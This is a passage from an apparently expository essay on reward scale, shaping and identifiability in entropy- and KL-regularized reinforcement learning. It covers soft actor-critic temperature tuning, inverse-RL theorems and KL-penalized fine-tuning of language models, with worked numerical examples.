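| Rewards multiplied by | Maximizer goes left | Boltzmann-rational agent goes left | Soft-optimal agent goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 0 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 55% | 38% |
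| 3.47 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 79% |

Rescaling the rewards changes how strongly the Boltzmann-rational agent favours the action with the higher Q*, but never which action it favours. The soft-optimal agent's more likely first action switches from right to left when the rewards are multiplied by about 3.5, where left's advantage in reward equals log 2. Even at the original scale, left is its most likely complete route, at 38%, against 31% for each route through the right. In a deterministic problem without discounting, rescaling never changes the order of complete routes by probability, but it can change the order of first actions, because an action's probability is the total over all the routes that begin with it.

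Shaping has no such effect. If the second state has a potential of 0.5, going right and the later actions each give a reward of 0.5. The second choice is then worth 0.5 + log 2, but going right is still worth 1 + log 2, so the agent still goes left 38% of the time.

Whether the agent gets an entropy bonus or a KL penalty also matters here. In a single choice, an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by a constant, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes. Over several steps, an agent with an entropy bonus collects an extra β log n for each choice among n actions, and in this example going right leads to an extra choice. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, the second choice is worth log(½e + ½e) = 1, and the agent goes left 55% of the time.

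Scaling the rewards can also reverse a KL-penalized agent's preference. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1, and going right leads to a choice between two actions with rewards of 1.3 and 0. With the uniform policy as reference, the agent goes left 54% of the time, partly because favoring the better action on the right would incur a KL penalty. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes this penalty small by comparison, and the agent goes left 9% of the time.

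### Reward scale in soft actor-critic

Solving the soft Bellman equation exactly is impossible for a robot with continuous joint movements. Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in January 2018, approximates the solution with neural networks. The critic estimates soft Q-values from stored experience. The actor outputs a distribution over actions, and training reduces the KL divergence between this distribution and the one proportional to exp(Q/β).

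Haarnoja et al. (2018) tested soft actor-critic on six simulated locomotion tasks and tuned the reward scale separately for each. The best scales were 5 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, 20 for a Humanoid with 17 action dimensions, and 10 for a Humanoid with 21. Because the entropy coefficient β was fixed at 1, these scales are equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 on the original rewards. The paper reports that reward scale was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning.

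They also varied the reward scale on the Ant task. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform, failed to exploit the reward and performed much worse. When they were too large, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became nearly deterministic and it got stuck in poor solutions because it explored too little. Intermediate scales gave faster learning and better final results.

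Only the failure at a small reward scale follows directly from the soft-optimal policy, because the objective then favours random movement. At a large scale, the exact optimum would be close to the reward-maximizing policy, which should score best in this experiment because the training curves measure reward without entropy. The poor results there come from how the agent searches for the optimum. The reward's scale therefore affected both the optimal policy and the agent's chance of reaching it.

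### Letting the algorithm set the temperature

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from that year, removed the need for this tuning. The right temperature is hard to find because rewards differ in size between tasks and grow during training as the policy improves.

One solution is to set a minimum entropy instead of a weight on the entropy term. The agent then maximizes expected return while keeping its entropy, averaged over the states it visits, at or above that minimum. Constraining the average lets the agent explore more in states where the best action is unclear and act more decisively where it is obvious.

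The standard way to handle such a condition is to add it to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and look for the weight at which the condition holds. Here the multiplier is the temperature β, which the algorithm lowers during training when the policy's entropy is above the target and raises when it is below.

The entropy target was minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah. It can be negative because the actions are continuous. An entropy of −1 per dimension corresponds to spreading actions evenly over an interval of width 0.37, within an allowed range of −1 to 1. The target therefore depends on the units of the actions, but no longer on the units of the reward.

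Haarnoja and colleagues compared this version with one whose temperature they had tuned for each task, using five training runs of each. The automatic version worked well on every task with the same rule for setting the target, and they conclude that it effectively removes the need to tune the temperature. They also trained a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time. Searching over temperatures on a robot like this would mean many more falls.

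Other papers have adopted the method for the same reason. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) applies it to underwater vehicles and notes that the reward scale no longer needs tuning. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) calls automatic temperature adjustment a key advancement and proposes constraining the entropy of whole trajectories.

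### Why a bound ignores the scale

Whether a policy satisfies an entropy bound depends only on its action probabilities and the states it visits. A KL bound also depends on the reference policy. Changing the reward therefore doesn't change which policies are permitted. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the best permitted policy remains the best. The same policy also remains the best under potential shaping, which changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

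A policy that maximizes return plus β times entropy also maximizes c times return plus cβ times entropy. So when the rewards are c times as large, the multiplier that enforces the same entropy bound is cβ, and the optimal policy stays the same. In the left/right example, the soft-optimal policy has a total entropy of 1.09 over the episode. If the agent must keep at least this much entropy, multiplying the rewards by ten raises β from 1 to 10, and the agent still goes left 38% of the time.

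The same thing happens in the formula for finding the multiplier of a KL bound. Macfarlane, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *SPO*, derive it as the β that minimizes

g(β) = βε + β E[log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β)].

Here ε is the largest average KL divergence allowed, E averages over states, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better an action is than the policy's average. If every advantage is multiplied by c, the new formula's value at cβ is c times the old formula's value at β. The β that minimizes the formula is therefore also multiplied by c, and A/β stays the same.

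This invariance holds only at the exact optimum. Training starts with an initial β and adjusts it gradually, so the reward's scale can still affect what the agent explores early on.

### Trust-region methods

Trust-region methods limit how far each update can move a policy from the previous one. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that a policy improves steadily if each update includes a KL penalty with weight 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage. Doubling the rewards doubles this weight, so the penalty scales with the reward. But with γ = 0.99 the weight is 39,600 times the largest absolute advantage, which would make the steps tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed bound on the KL divergence to allow larger steps.

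In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explained the bound differently. They argued that no single β works well across problems, or even throughout one problem, because conditions change as the agent learns. They also tried adapting β after each update, halving it if the policy moved less than two thirds of a target distance and doubling it if the policy moved more than one and a half times that distance.

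The results give only weak support for adapting β. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the adaptive penalty averaged between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the target. Fixed penalties of 1, 3 and 10 averaged 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. Individual tasks may still need different weights, but a tenfold change in β made little difference to the average. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, did better than both methods, scoring up to 0.82. Reward scale doesn't affect clipping, because multiplying every advantage by c multiplies the clipped objective by c.

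*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) bounds the KL term instead of weighting it because the reward and the KL term are on an arbitrary relative scale, which makes a weight hard to choose. *V-MPO* (2019) also finds specifying a KL bound more convenient than tuning a weight. Macfarlane and colleagues add that a penalty could require an extensive search for a new weight in every environment. They found one bound that worked in all of theirs, although their listed settings use 0.2 for continuous tasks and 0.5 for discrete ones. An entropy-based method in the same comparison needed its rewards multiplied by 10 for Rubik's Cube but left unchanged for the puzzle game Sokoban.

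For these methods the reference is the previous policy, so it changes with every update. Suppose two exact learners start from the same policy and one has all its rewards doubled. Under a fixed bound, their first updates are the same, so they share a reference for the second update, and every later update is the same too.

### Penalties and bounds match one reward at a time

A KL penalty and a KL bound can always produce the same policy for a given reward. *Advanced Policies* (2020) gives a short argument. Let π be the best policy under a KL penalty, and let δ be its distance from the reference. A policy with a higher expected reward and a distance of at most δ would have a penalty no larger than π's, so it would score higher than π under the penalized objective, which is impossible because π is the best. So π is also the best policy within a bound of δ.

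However, δ depends on the reward. The delivery robot's reference policy goes through the park one time in ten. With β = 1 and the original rewards, the robot goes through the park 18% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.03 from the reference. With doubled rewards, it does so 31% of the time, at a divergence of 0.17. No single bound reproduces both policies, because the first requires a bound of 0.03 and the second a bound of 0.17. If the bound stayed at 0.03 when the rewards doubled, the robot would still go through the park 18% of the time, and the matching β would be 2.

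A fixed β and a fixed bound therefore sort reward functions into different equivalence classes. R and 2R usually lead to different policies under a fixed β, but they lead to the same policy under a fixed bound, however small the rewards are. Suppose the robot has no reference policy but must keep an entropy of at least 0.64 at the fork. It takes the park 67% of the time whether the park is better by 0.7 or by 0.0007, and 33% of the time if the park is worse by 0.0007. With an entropy bonus at β = 1 instead of the bound, it would choose almost evenly whether the park was better or worse by 0.0007.

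A bound on average entropy or KL divergence also has only one multiplier for all states, so rescaling the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the rewards in every state are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose the robot starts half its trips at this fork and half at an identical one, and must keep an average entropy of 0.64 across the two. It takes the park 67% of the time at both. If the rewards double at the second fork only, it takes the park 61% of the time at the first and 71% at the second.

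## Theorems on which rewards give the same soft policy

With a fixed temperature β, doubling the rewards usually changes the soft-optimal policy, but potential shaping never does. From 2021 on, researchers studying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, worked out all the changes to the reward that leave the policy the same. These changes can't be detected from behaviour, however much of it is observed.

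### Rebuilding a reward from a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) asked in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* which reward functions make a given policy soft-optimal. They assumed that rewards depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, and that the observer knows the policy, the transition rule, γ and β.

The soft-optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s). Since Q(s, a) is also the reward plus γE[V(s′)],

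R(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except V. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the policy says nothing about V: if we replace V with any function v of states, the formula gives a reward whose soft-optimal policy is π and whose soft value is v. To check this, use v as the value of the next states. Each action's payoff is then R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = β log π(a|s) + v(s), and the state is worth

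β log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/β) = v(s) + β log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

The delivery robot takes the park 67% of the time and the street 33% of the time when β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.40 and −1.10. With v fixed at zero for the depot, three choices of v at the fork and in the park give these rewards:

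| v at the fork | v in the park | Street | Entering the park | Leaving the park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | −1.10 | −9.40 | 10 |

The first row has the true rewards. A robot with any of the three would behave in exactly the same way.

Counting dimensions gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward of this kind has 40 numbers and a policy has 30 free probabilities, so the policy leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

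Analysts can determine v with the economists' anchor action, whose payoff they set to zero in every state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a more general condition, due to van der Laan and colleagues, which requires only knowing a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. If we know that tossing a fair coin at the fork earns nothing on average, and that leaving the park earns nothing, the rewards at the fork must be −0.35 for the street and 0.35 for the park.

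### Two noisy policies with the same equivalence classes

Suppose v and w both go into the formula with the same policy. The second reward minus the first is

(w − v)(s) − γE[(w − v)(s′)],

which is potential shaping with Φ = v − w, averaged over next states. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, shaping is therefore the only freedom left.

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state too, which brings in next-state redistribution. Their Theorem 3.3 states that two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and that the same holds for the Boltzmann-rational policy. (These are Theorems 46 and 45 in Skalse and Abate.)

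The Boltzmann-rational case needs its own argument, because that policy uses the ordinary optimal values Q*. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q*-values in a state. The best action is also the most likely one, so we can compute how far each action falls short of the best:

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = β log(π(a|s) / maxₐ′ π(a′|s)).

Adding V*(s) − γE[V*(s′)] to this gives the expected reward. Any function of states can replace V* here too, so the observer can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping.

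| What two reward functions share | Changes that preserve it | Dimensions of the class, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational policy at a fixed β | potential shaping, next-state redistribution | 370 |
| Soft-optimal policy at a fixed β | potential shaping, next-state redistribution | 370 |
| Policy ordering | potential shaping, next-state redistribution, positive scaling | 371 |
| Optimal policies | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | 400 |

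The last column is for 10 states and 4 actions, with rewards that may depend on the next state, so a reward function consists of 400 numbers. Scaling adds one dimension to the class for policy ordering. The class for optimal policies has all 400 dimensions when each state has a single best action, because a small enough change to any of the numbers leaves the best actions unchanged.

Reward functions with the same soft-optimal policy have the same policy ordering, and therefore the same optimal policies. So an engineer can infer a reward from a soft-optimal demonstrator, give it to a pure maximizer in the same environment, and get the same behavior as with the true reward.

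The first two rows don't depend on β. If two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy at β = 1, their soft-optimal policies also match at β = 0.01, and their Boltzmann-rational policies match at every temperature. Neither row includes positive scaling, which leaves these policies unchanged only when every policy has the same expected return.

### Why a continuous rule can't ignore scale

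Proposition 61 of Skalse and Abate shows that no continuous rule for choosing a noisy policy can ignore the scale of the reward the way a pure maximizer does. Continuous here means that small enough changes in the reward cause only small changes in the action probabilities.

Let f be a continuous function from rewards to policies such that f(cR) = f(R) for every reward R and every c > 0. As c shrinks to zero, cR approaches the zero reward, so f(cR) approaches f(0) by continuity. Hence f(R) = f(0) for every R, so f gives every reward the same policy.

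With β fixed, the robot's choices approach an even split as its rewards shrink towards zero. If its policy did not depend on the scale of the rewards, the robot would have to split its choices evenly at the original scale too.

A pure maximizer avoids this conclusion because its policy isn't continuous in the reward. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the reward can switch it from always taking one to always taking the other. Under a hard bound on entropy or KL divergence, the policy also doesn't depend on the reward's scale, and it avoids the conclusion because it is discontinuous at zero reward. For example, the robot that must keep an entropy of at least 0.64 jumps from taking the park 33% of the time to 67% as soon as the park becomes the better route. When the two routes are equally good, every permitted mixture is optimal, and no choice among them would remove the jump.

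If the entropy bound is loose, the policy can also jump at other reward functions. Suppose an agent has three actions with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and must keep an entropy of at least 0.5. If the first reward is raised slightly, the agent takes the first action about 80% of the time. If the second is raised slightly instead, it takes the first action about 20% of the time.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a rule could be sensitive to scale only near zero reward, but they consider this somewhat unnatural. But engineers use hard bounds precisely because the reward's scale then stops mattering.

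However, a hard bound can produce fewer policies than a fixed β. With a fixed β, the robot can take the park with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the gap in reward, whereas with the entropy bound every nonzero gap leads to either 67% or 33%. The same happens in larger problems. With 10 states and 4 actions, ignoring scale reduces the 30 numbers that matter to 29, which is one too few to cover all the policies that give every action nonzero probability.

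### What noise reveals

An optimal robot always goes through the park, so an observer learns that the park is better but not by how much. If the robot is instead soft-optimal with a known β, the observer can also work out that the park is better by 0.7.

Skalse and Abate show that, except in a problem with one state and two actions, knowing which policies are optimal is not enough in general to determine the policy ordering. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, each state has 15 possible sets of optimal actions, which gives 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, combinations across all states. There are infinitely many policy orderings, so some different orderings must have the same optimal actions.

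Skalse and colleagues find that noise in comparisons has the same advantage. Suppose an evaluator compares trajectory fragments and makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β. With unlimited data, the frequencies of the evaluator's choices determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. They even distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping or a constant shift, because the evaluator also compares single transitions with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. An evaluator who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the returns. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on repeating each comparison enough times to measure how often each fragment is chosen.

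With limited data, too much noise in the robot's choices also makes the reward gap between the routes hard to estimate. Suppose the true gap is 0.7 and an observer who knows β watches the robot make 100 trips. With β = 1, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2. With β = 10, the robot chooses almost at random and the standard error is about 2. With β = 0.1, the robot takes the street less than once in a thousand trips, so there is a 91% chance that the observer never sees it do so, in which case the data set no upper limit on the gap.

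### Guessing the temperature wrong

Observers rarely know β. Suppose the true temperature is β and the observer assumes kβ. The observer's formula gives kβ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Since β log π(a|s) is really R(s, a) − V(s) + γE[V(s′)], this equals

kR(s, a) + (v − kV)(s) − γE[(v − kV)(s′)].

If an observer assumes a β that is k times the robot's true β, the reward it infers is the true reward multiplied by k, plus potential shaping. For example, if the observer assumes β is 2 when it is 1, the park seems better by 1.4 instead of 0.7. The inferred reward still ranks policies correctly.

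Theorems 57 and 59 of Skalse and Abate add a converse. When an observer assumes that a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal, a wrong temperature is the only modeling error guaranteed to preserve the policy ordering for every reward. The error may vary with the reward function but not with the state. Suppose the better route is better by 1 at each of two forks, and the demonstrator's temperature β is 1 at the first fork and 0.5 at the second. An observer who assumes β = 1 at both infers gaps of 1 and 2, and wrongly concludes that a mistake at the second fork is twice as bad as one at the first.

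Confusing soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents can cause worse errors. In the left/right example, the soft-optimal agent goes left only 38% of the time, although left has the higher reward, because going right leads to more entropy. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that going right is better by 0.49, which reverses the true preference.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more errors if the observer only wants the optimal policies. By Theorem 56, it yields the correct optimal policies for any demonstrator that gives every action some probability and takes the optimal actions most often in each state. The robot with different temperatures at the two forks meets this condition, but the soft-optimal agent in the left/right example doesn't. By Theorem 58, a model in which the demonstrator is always optimal has no such tolerance.

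A recovered reward that orders policies correctly can still give the wrong answer when another reward is added to it. Suppose the city introduces a charge of 1 for entering the park. The park was better than the street by 0.7, so the street is now better by 0.3. The observer who inferred a gap of 1.4 would subtract 1 and still recommend the park. The doubled reward can also mispredict a soft policy, because it gives the right probabilities only with β = 2.

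### New dynamics and new discount factors

As with plain maximization, these equivalences hold only for a given transition rule and discount factor. An engineer might learn a reward in a simulator and then use it on a real robot, where the transition probabilities are slightly different. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 52 that if the inference method can't detect next-state redistribution, the learned reward is not guaranteed to give even the right optimal policies on the robot. This applies to inference from optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies.

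In the example of the dry or wet depot, suppose the true reward is 2 either way. A reward of −498 for dry and 502 for wet has the same average when the chance of a dry depot is 50%, so we can't tell the two rewards apart from the robot's behaviour. If that chance rises to 51%, the true reward still averages 2 but the other one averages −8.

Any two different probability distributions over next states give two independent equations for the rewards of those next states. The rewards can therefore be chosen so that their average under the old transition probabilities stays the same while their average under the new ones takes any value. This can be done separately for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

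Theorem 53 expresses the failure as a distance between reward functions, which Skalse and Abate compute after removing the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 when two reward functions order all policies the same way, and 1 when they order them in opposite ways. For any observed policy and any change in the transition rule, however small, two reward functions can both fit the policy and have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 under the new rule. To construct such a pair, take a reward D that averages zero under the old rule but not under the new one. Adding or subtracting 1000D does not change the old behaviour, but under the new rule D outweighs the original reward, so the two resulting reward functions rank policies in nearly opposite ways.

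Theorems 54 and 55 reach the same conclusions for a change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect the transitions somewhere. The cause is potential shaping. If the park has a potential of −100, entering it gives a reward of −90 and leaving it gives 103. With γ = 0.9, the route is worth −90 + 0.9 × 103 = 2.7, as before. With γ = 0.89, it is worth 1.67 under the shaped rewards, less than the street's 2, but would be worth 2.67 under the true rewards.

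These examples need very large rewards that almost cancel. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, a shift of one percentage point between dry and wet can change the street's average reward by at most 0.2. The theorems rule out a guarantee for every reward function, but they still allow transfer when the environments are similar and there are good reasons to think the rewards are moderate.

Theorems 62 and 63 extend the problem to observers who assume the wrong transition rule or discount factor for the demonstrator's environment. These observers are not guaranteed to recover the right optimal policies. A wrong discount factor distorts the balance between early and late rewards, whereas a wrong temperature rescales the whole reward by one number.

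### Watching the same agent in different conditions

The policy depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, and a second environment can separate them. Suppose we observe the robot under two discount factors. It takes the park 67% of the time with γ = 0.9 and 38% of the time with γ = 0.5, so the log-odds are 0.7 and −0.5. Only the discounted reward for leaving the park has changed. The discount factors differ by 0.4 and the log-odds by 1.2, so that reward is 3. Entering the park therefore gives 2 less immediate reward than taking the street.

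Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments determine that reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their transition rules or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* restates their condition in terms of shaping.

According to that 2022 paper, identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second could produce the same shaped reward. This happens at the robot's fork because the robot never returns there. Adding the same number to the rewards for both routes doesn't change its soft policy in either environment, so we can't determine the overall level of reward at the fork.

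The estimate is also more precise when the environments differ more. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the log-odds changes the estimated reward for leaving the park by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

Without an entropy bonus, observing an agent even in several environments can't determine the reward's scale. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and Singh, who showed that observing an optimal agent in suitably chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to scaling and a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, for rewards whose effects may differ between environments, linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even if the reward remains partly unknown.

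A deadline can help identify the reward function, as a second environment can. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied soft-optimal agents in deterministic problems that last a fixed number of steps, with the same reward function at every step. Cao and colleagues extended their analysis to stochastic problems. Suppose a robot in room A or room B can stay or switch at each step, and earns nothing after the last one. On the last step, its log-odds of staying give the difference in reward between staying and switching in each room. One step earlier, the log-odds also include the discounted difference in value between being in A and being in B with one step left, so the change in the log-odds gives that difference. The result is three equations for four rewards, which determine the rewards up to a constant added to all four.

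The method fails if the robot has to switch rooms at every step and can choose only how to do so. We could then add a number c to every reward in A and subtract c/γ from every reward in B. All policies visit the rooms at the same times, so their returns would all change by the same amount.

### Simpler rewards, continuous spaces and limited data

Assuming that the reward has a simple form also narrows it down. Skalse and colleagues note that next-state redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that depends on the state alone can be identified. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse, with few nonzero entries, or has low rank.

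Such assumptions help only if they are true. If we assume that the robot's reward depends only on the state it leaves, and that the reward for leaving the depot is zero, then the reward for leaving the park must be 0.78, since 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.7. Assuming that the reward is sparse doesn't identify a unique one, because a single reward of 0.78 for leaving the park, of 0.7 for entering it or of −0.7 for the street would explain the behaviour equally well. The true reward has two nonzero entries, so none of these is right. With γ = 0.5, the robot would take the park 60% of the time under the first reward and 67% under the other two, but it actually takes it 38% of the time.

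*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and joint movements of a robot arm. The soft-optimal policy still determines the reward up to potential shaping, except on sets of probability zero.

They also ask how many demonstrations an observer needs. They assume a problem of fixed length and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and measure the error in the estimated weights. Errors count for more in directions that strongly affect the fit to the demonstrations, and for nothing in directions that leave the policy unchanged. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. This upper bound on the error holds even if the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal for any reward of the assumed form, in which case the estimate approaches the weights that best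 fit its behaviour. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with rewards of the form β log p(a|s), where p is the fitted policy. This is the formula for rebuilding a reward with v set to zero in every state.

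## KL-penalized fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty uses the original model as the reference policy. The result depends on the reward's scale, as it did for the delivery robot, and on what the original model tended to write.

### Rules of music as a reward

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the method to a small network that predicted the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The network's own melodies were dull, and 63% of their notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. The researchers turned rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, into a reward function, and trained a copy of the network to maximize

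E[R]/c − KL,

where KL is the divergence of the copy from the original network. Multiplying this by c gives E[R] − c·KL, so c is the temperature β.

The repetition almost disappeared. A network trained only on the rules, with nothing to keep it close to the original network, produced notes that were no more likely under the original network than random notes.

Jaques and colleagues set every number by hand. They chose c = 0.5 for melodies because the results sounded best to them, and c = 2.85 for drug-like molecules. Each excessively repeated note received a penalty of 100, whereas a melody with a unique highest or lowest note received a reward of only 3 at its end. The rule about unique notes had little effect, which they attributed to the small reward. Their discount factor of 0.5 would also have weakened it, since it made a reward of 3 worth less than 0.1 five notes earlier.

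### The tilted policy

For a language model, let x be the prompt and y a complete response. On each prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

This is a single choice with a KL penalty, so the formula for such choices applies, and the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the *tilted policy*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one.

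Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.5, 0.3e = 0.82 and 0.2e² = 1.48. Dividing by the sum, 2.79, gives the first row of this table:

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Rewards | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |
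| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 |

Doubling the rewards shifts probability towards C, and halving β would do the same, because R and β appear in the formula only as the ratio R/β. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies all the weights by e⁵, which cancels. The last row uses the original rewards with a different reference policy, and the response with the lowest reward remains the most likely.

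The tilted policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy already produces. If the highest and lowest rewards for a prompt differ by W, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(W/β). With β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion stays rare unless its reward exceeds the others' by about 20. With β = 0.02, a reward advantage of about 0.4 is enough to make it common.

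### Ranking policies by their distance from the optimum

Taking logarithms in the formula for the tilted policy gives

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for R gives the objective the same form as it had with an entropy bonus:

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Because the first term is the same for every policy, a policy's score depends only on its KL divergence from the tilted policy. In the example, the tilted policy scores log 2.79, or 1.03, and the original model scores 0.70. The policy that maximizes reward alone always gives C. It scores 0.39, less than the original model, because its divergence from that model, log 5 or 1.61, is subtracted from its reward of 2.

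Two reward functions with the same tilted policy, β and reference policy therefore rank all other policies the same way, because any policy's scores under the two differ by β log Z₂ − β log Z₁, which doesn't depend on the policy. Conversely, if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, they have the same optimal policy.

Under plain maximization, two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and rewards of 0, 0, 2 for A, B and C both make C optimal, but they rank some random mixtures of the three differently. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the optimal policies also differ, and the second set of rewards gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65.

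For a fixed β and reference, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give the same tilted policy exactly when R₂ − R₁ = β log(Z₂/Z₁) for every response that the reference can produce. The right-hand side depends only on the prompt, so reward functions are equivalent when they differ by a per-prompt shift on those responses. Such shifts preserve the ranking of all policies, so even if a network is too small to represent the tilted policy exactly, the best policy it can represent stays the same. Under plain maximization, two reward functions that share only their optimal policy may have different best policies among those that a network can represent.

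If β or the reference can also vary, many more combinations of reward, reference and β give the same tilted policy. For example, a uniform reference with rewards of −0.69, −0.20 and 0.39 gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. Recovering the reward from the trained policy, even up to a per-prompt shift, therefore requires knowing the reference and β.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the identity to separate learning which response is best from learning the whole tilted policy. When the reward model is trained on n human comparisons, the expected loss from picking the wrong top response shrinks exponentially in n, whereas earlier bounds for the whole policy shrink only as 1/n. Kang assumes that the best response to each prompt beats every other by some minimum margin. This is a strong assumption for text, where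 moving a comma usually gives a response that is almost as good.

### Zero and unit in the first reward models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten reward with a learned one. They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Labelers chose the best of four outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model whose scores predicted those choices through Luce's formula. They then shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs.

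Later projects at OpenAI shifted the reward scores in a similar way but did not rescale them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) took the same approach, as did Ouyang and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT.

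| Task | What averages 0 | Unit of reward | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations, 2019 | reference model's outputs | standard deviation | adjusted to reach a KL of 6 or 10 |
| News summaries, 2019 | reference model's outputs | standard deviation | 0.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | reference model's outputs | standard deviation | 0.03 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | human-written summaries | judges' log-odds | several values |
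| Book summaries, 2021 | human-written summaries | judges' log-odds | mostly 0.02 |
| Following instructions, 2022 | human demonstrations | judges' log-odds | 0.02 |

The β values in the last column are in different units, so 0.03 in one row may be a stronger or weaker penalty than 0.02 in another.

Rescaling to variance 1 means the result no longer depends on the scale of the raw scores, because R and 2R become the same reward. This is consistent with the theorem that every continuous rule depends on scale, since a constant reward has a standard deviation of zero and can't be rescaled. But rescaling makes per-prompt shifts matter. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the scores for each kind have a standard deviation of 1. If the reward model gives responses to easy prompts 4 extra points, the overall standard deviation rises to √5, or 2.24. Rescaling then divides every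 gap by 2.24, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 2.24. Labelers only compared outputs for the same prompt, so their choices don't constrain such shifts.

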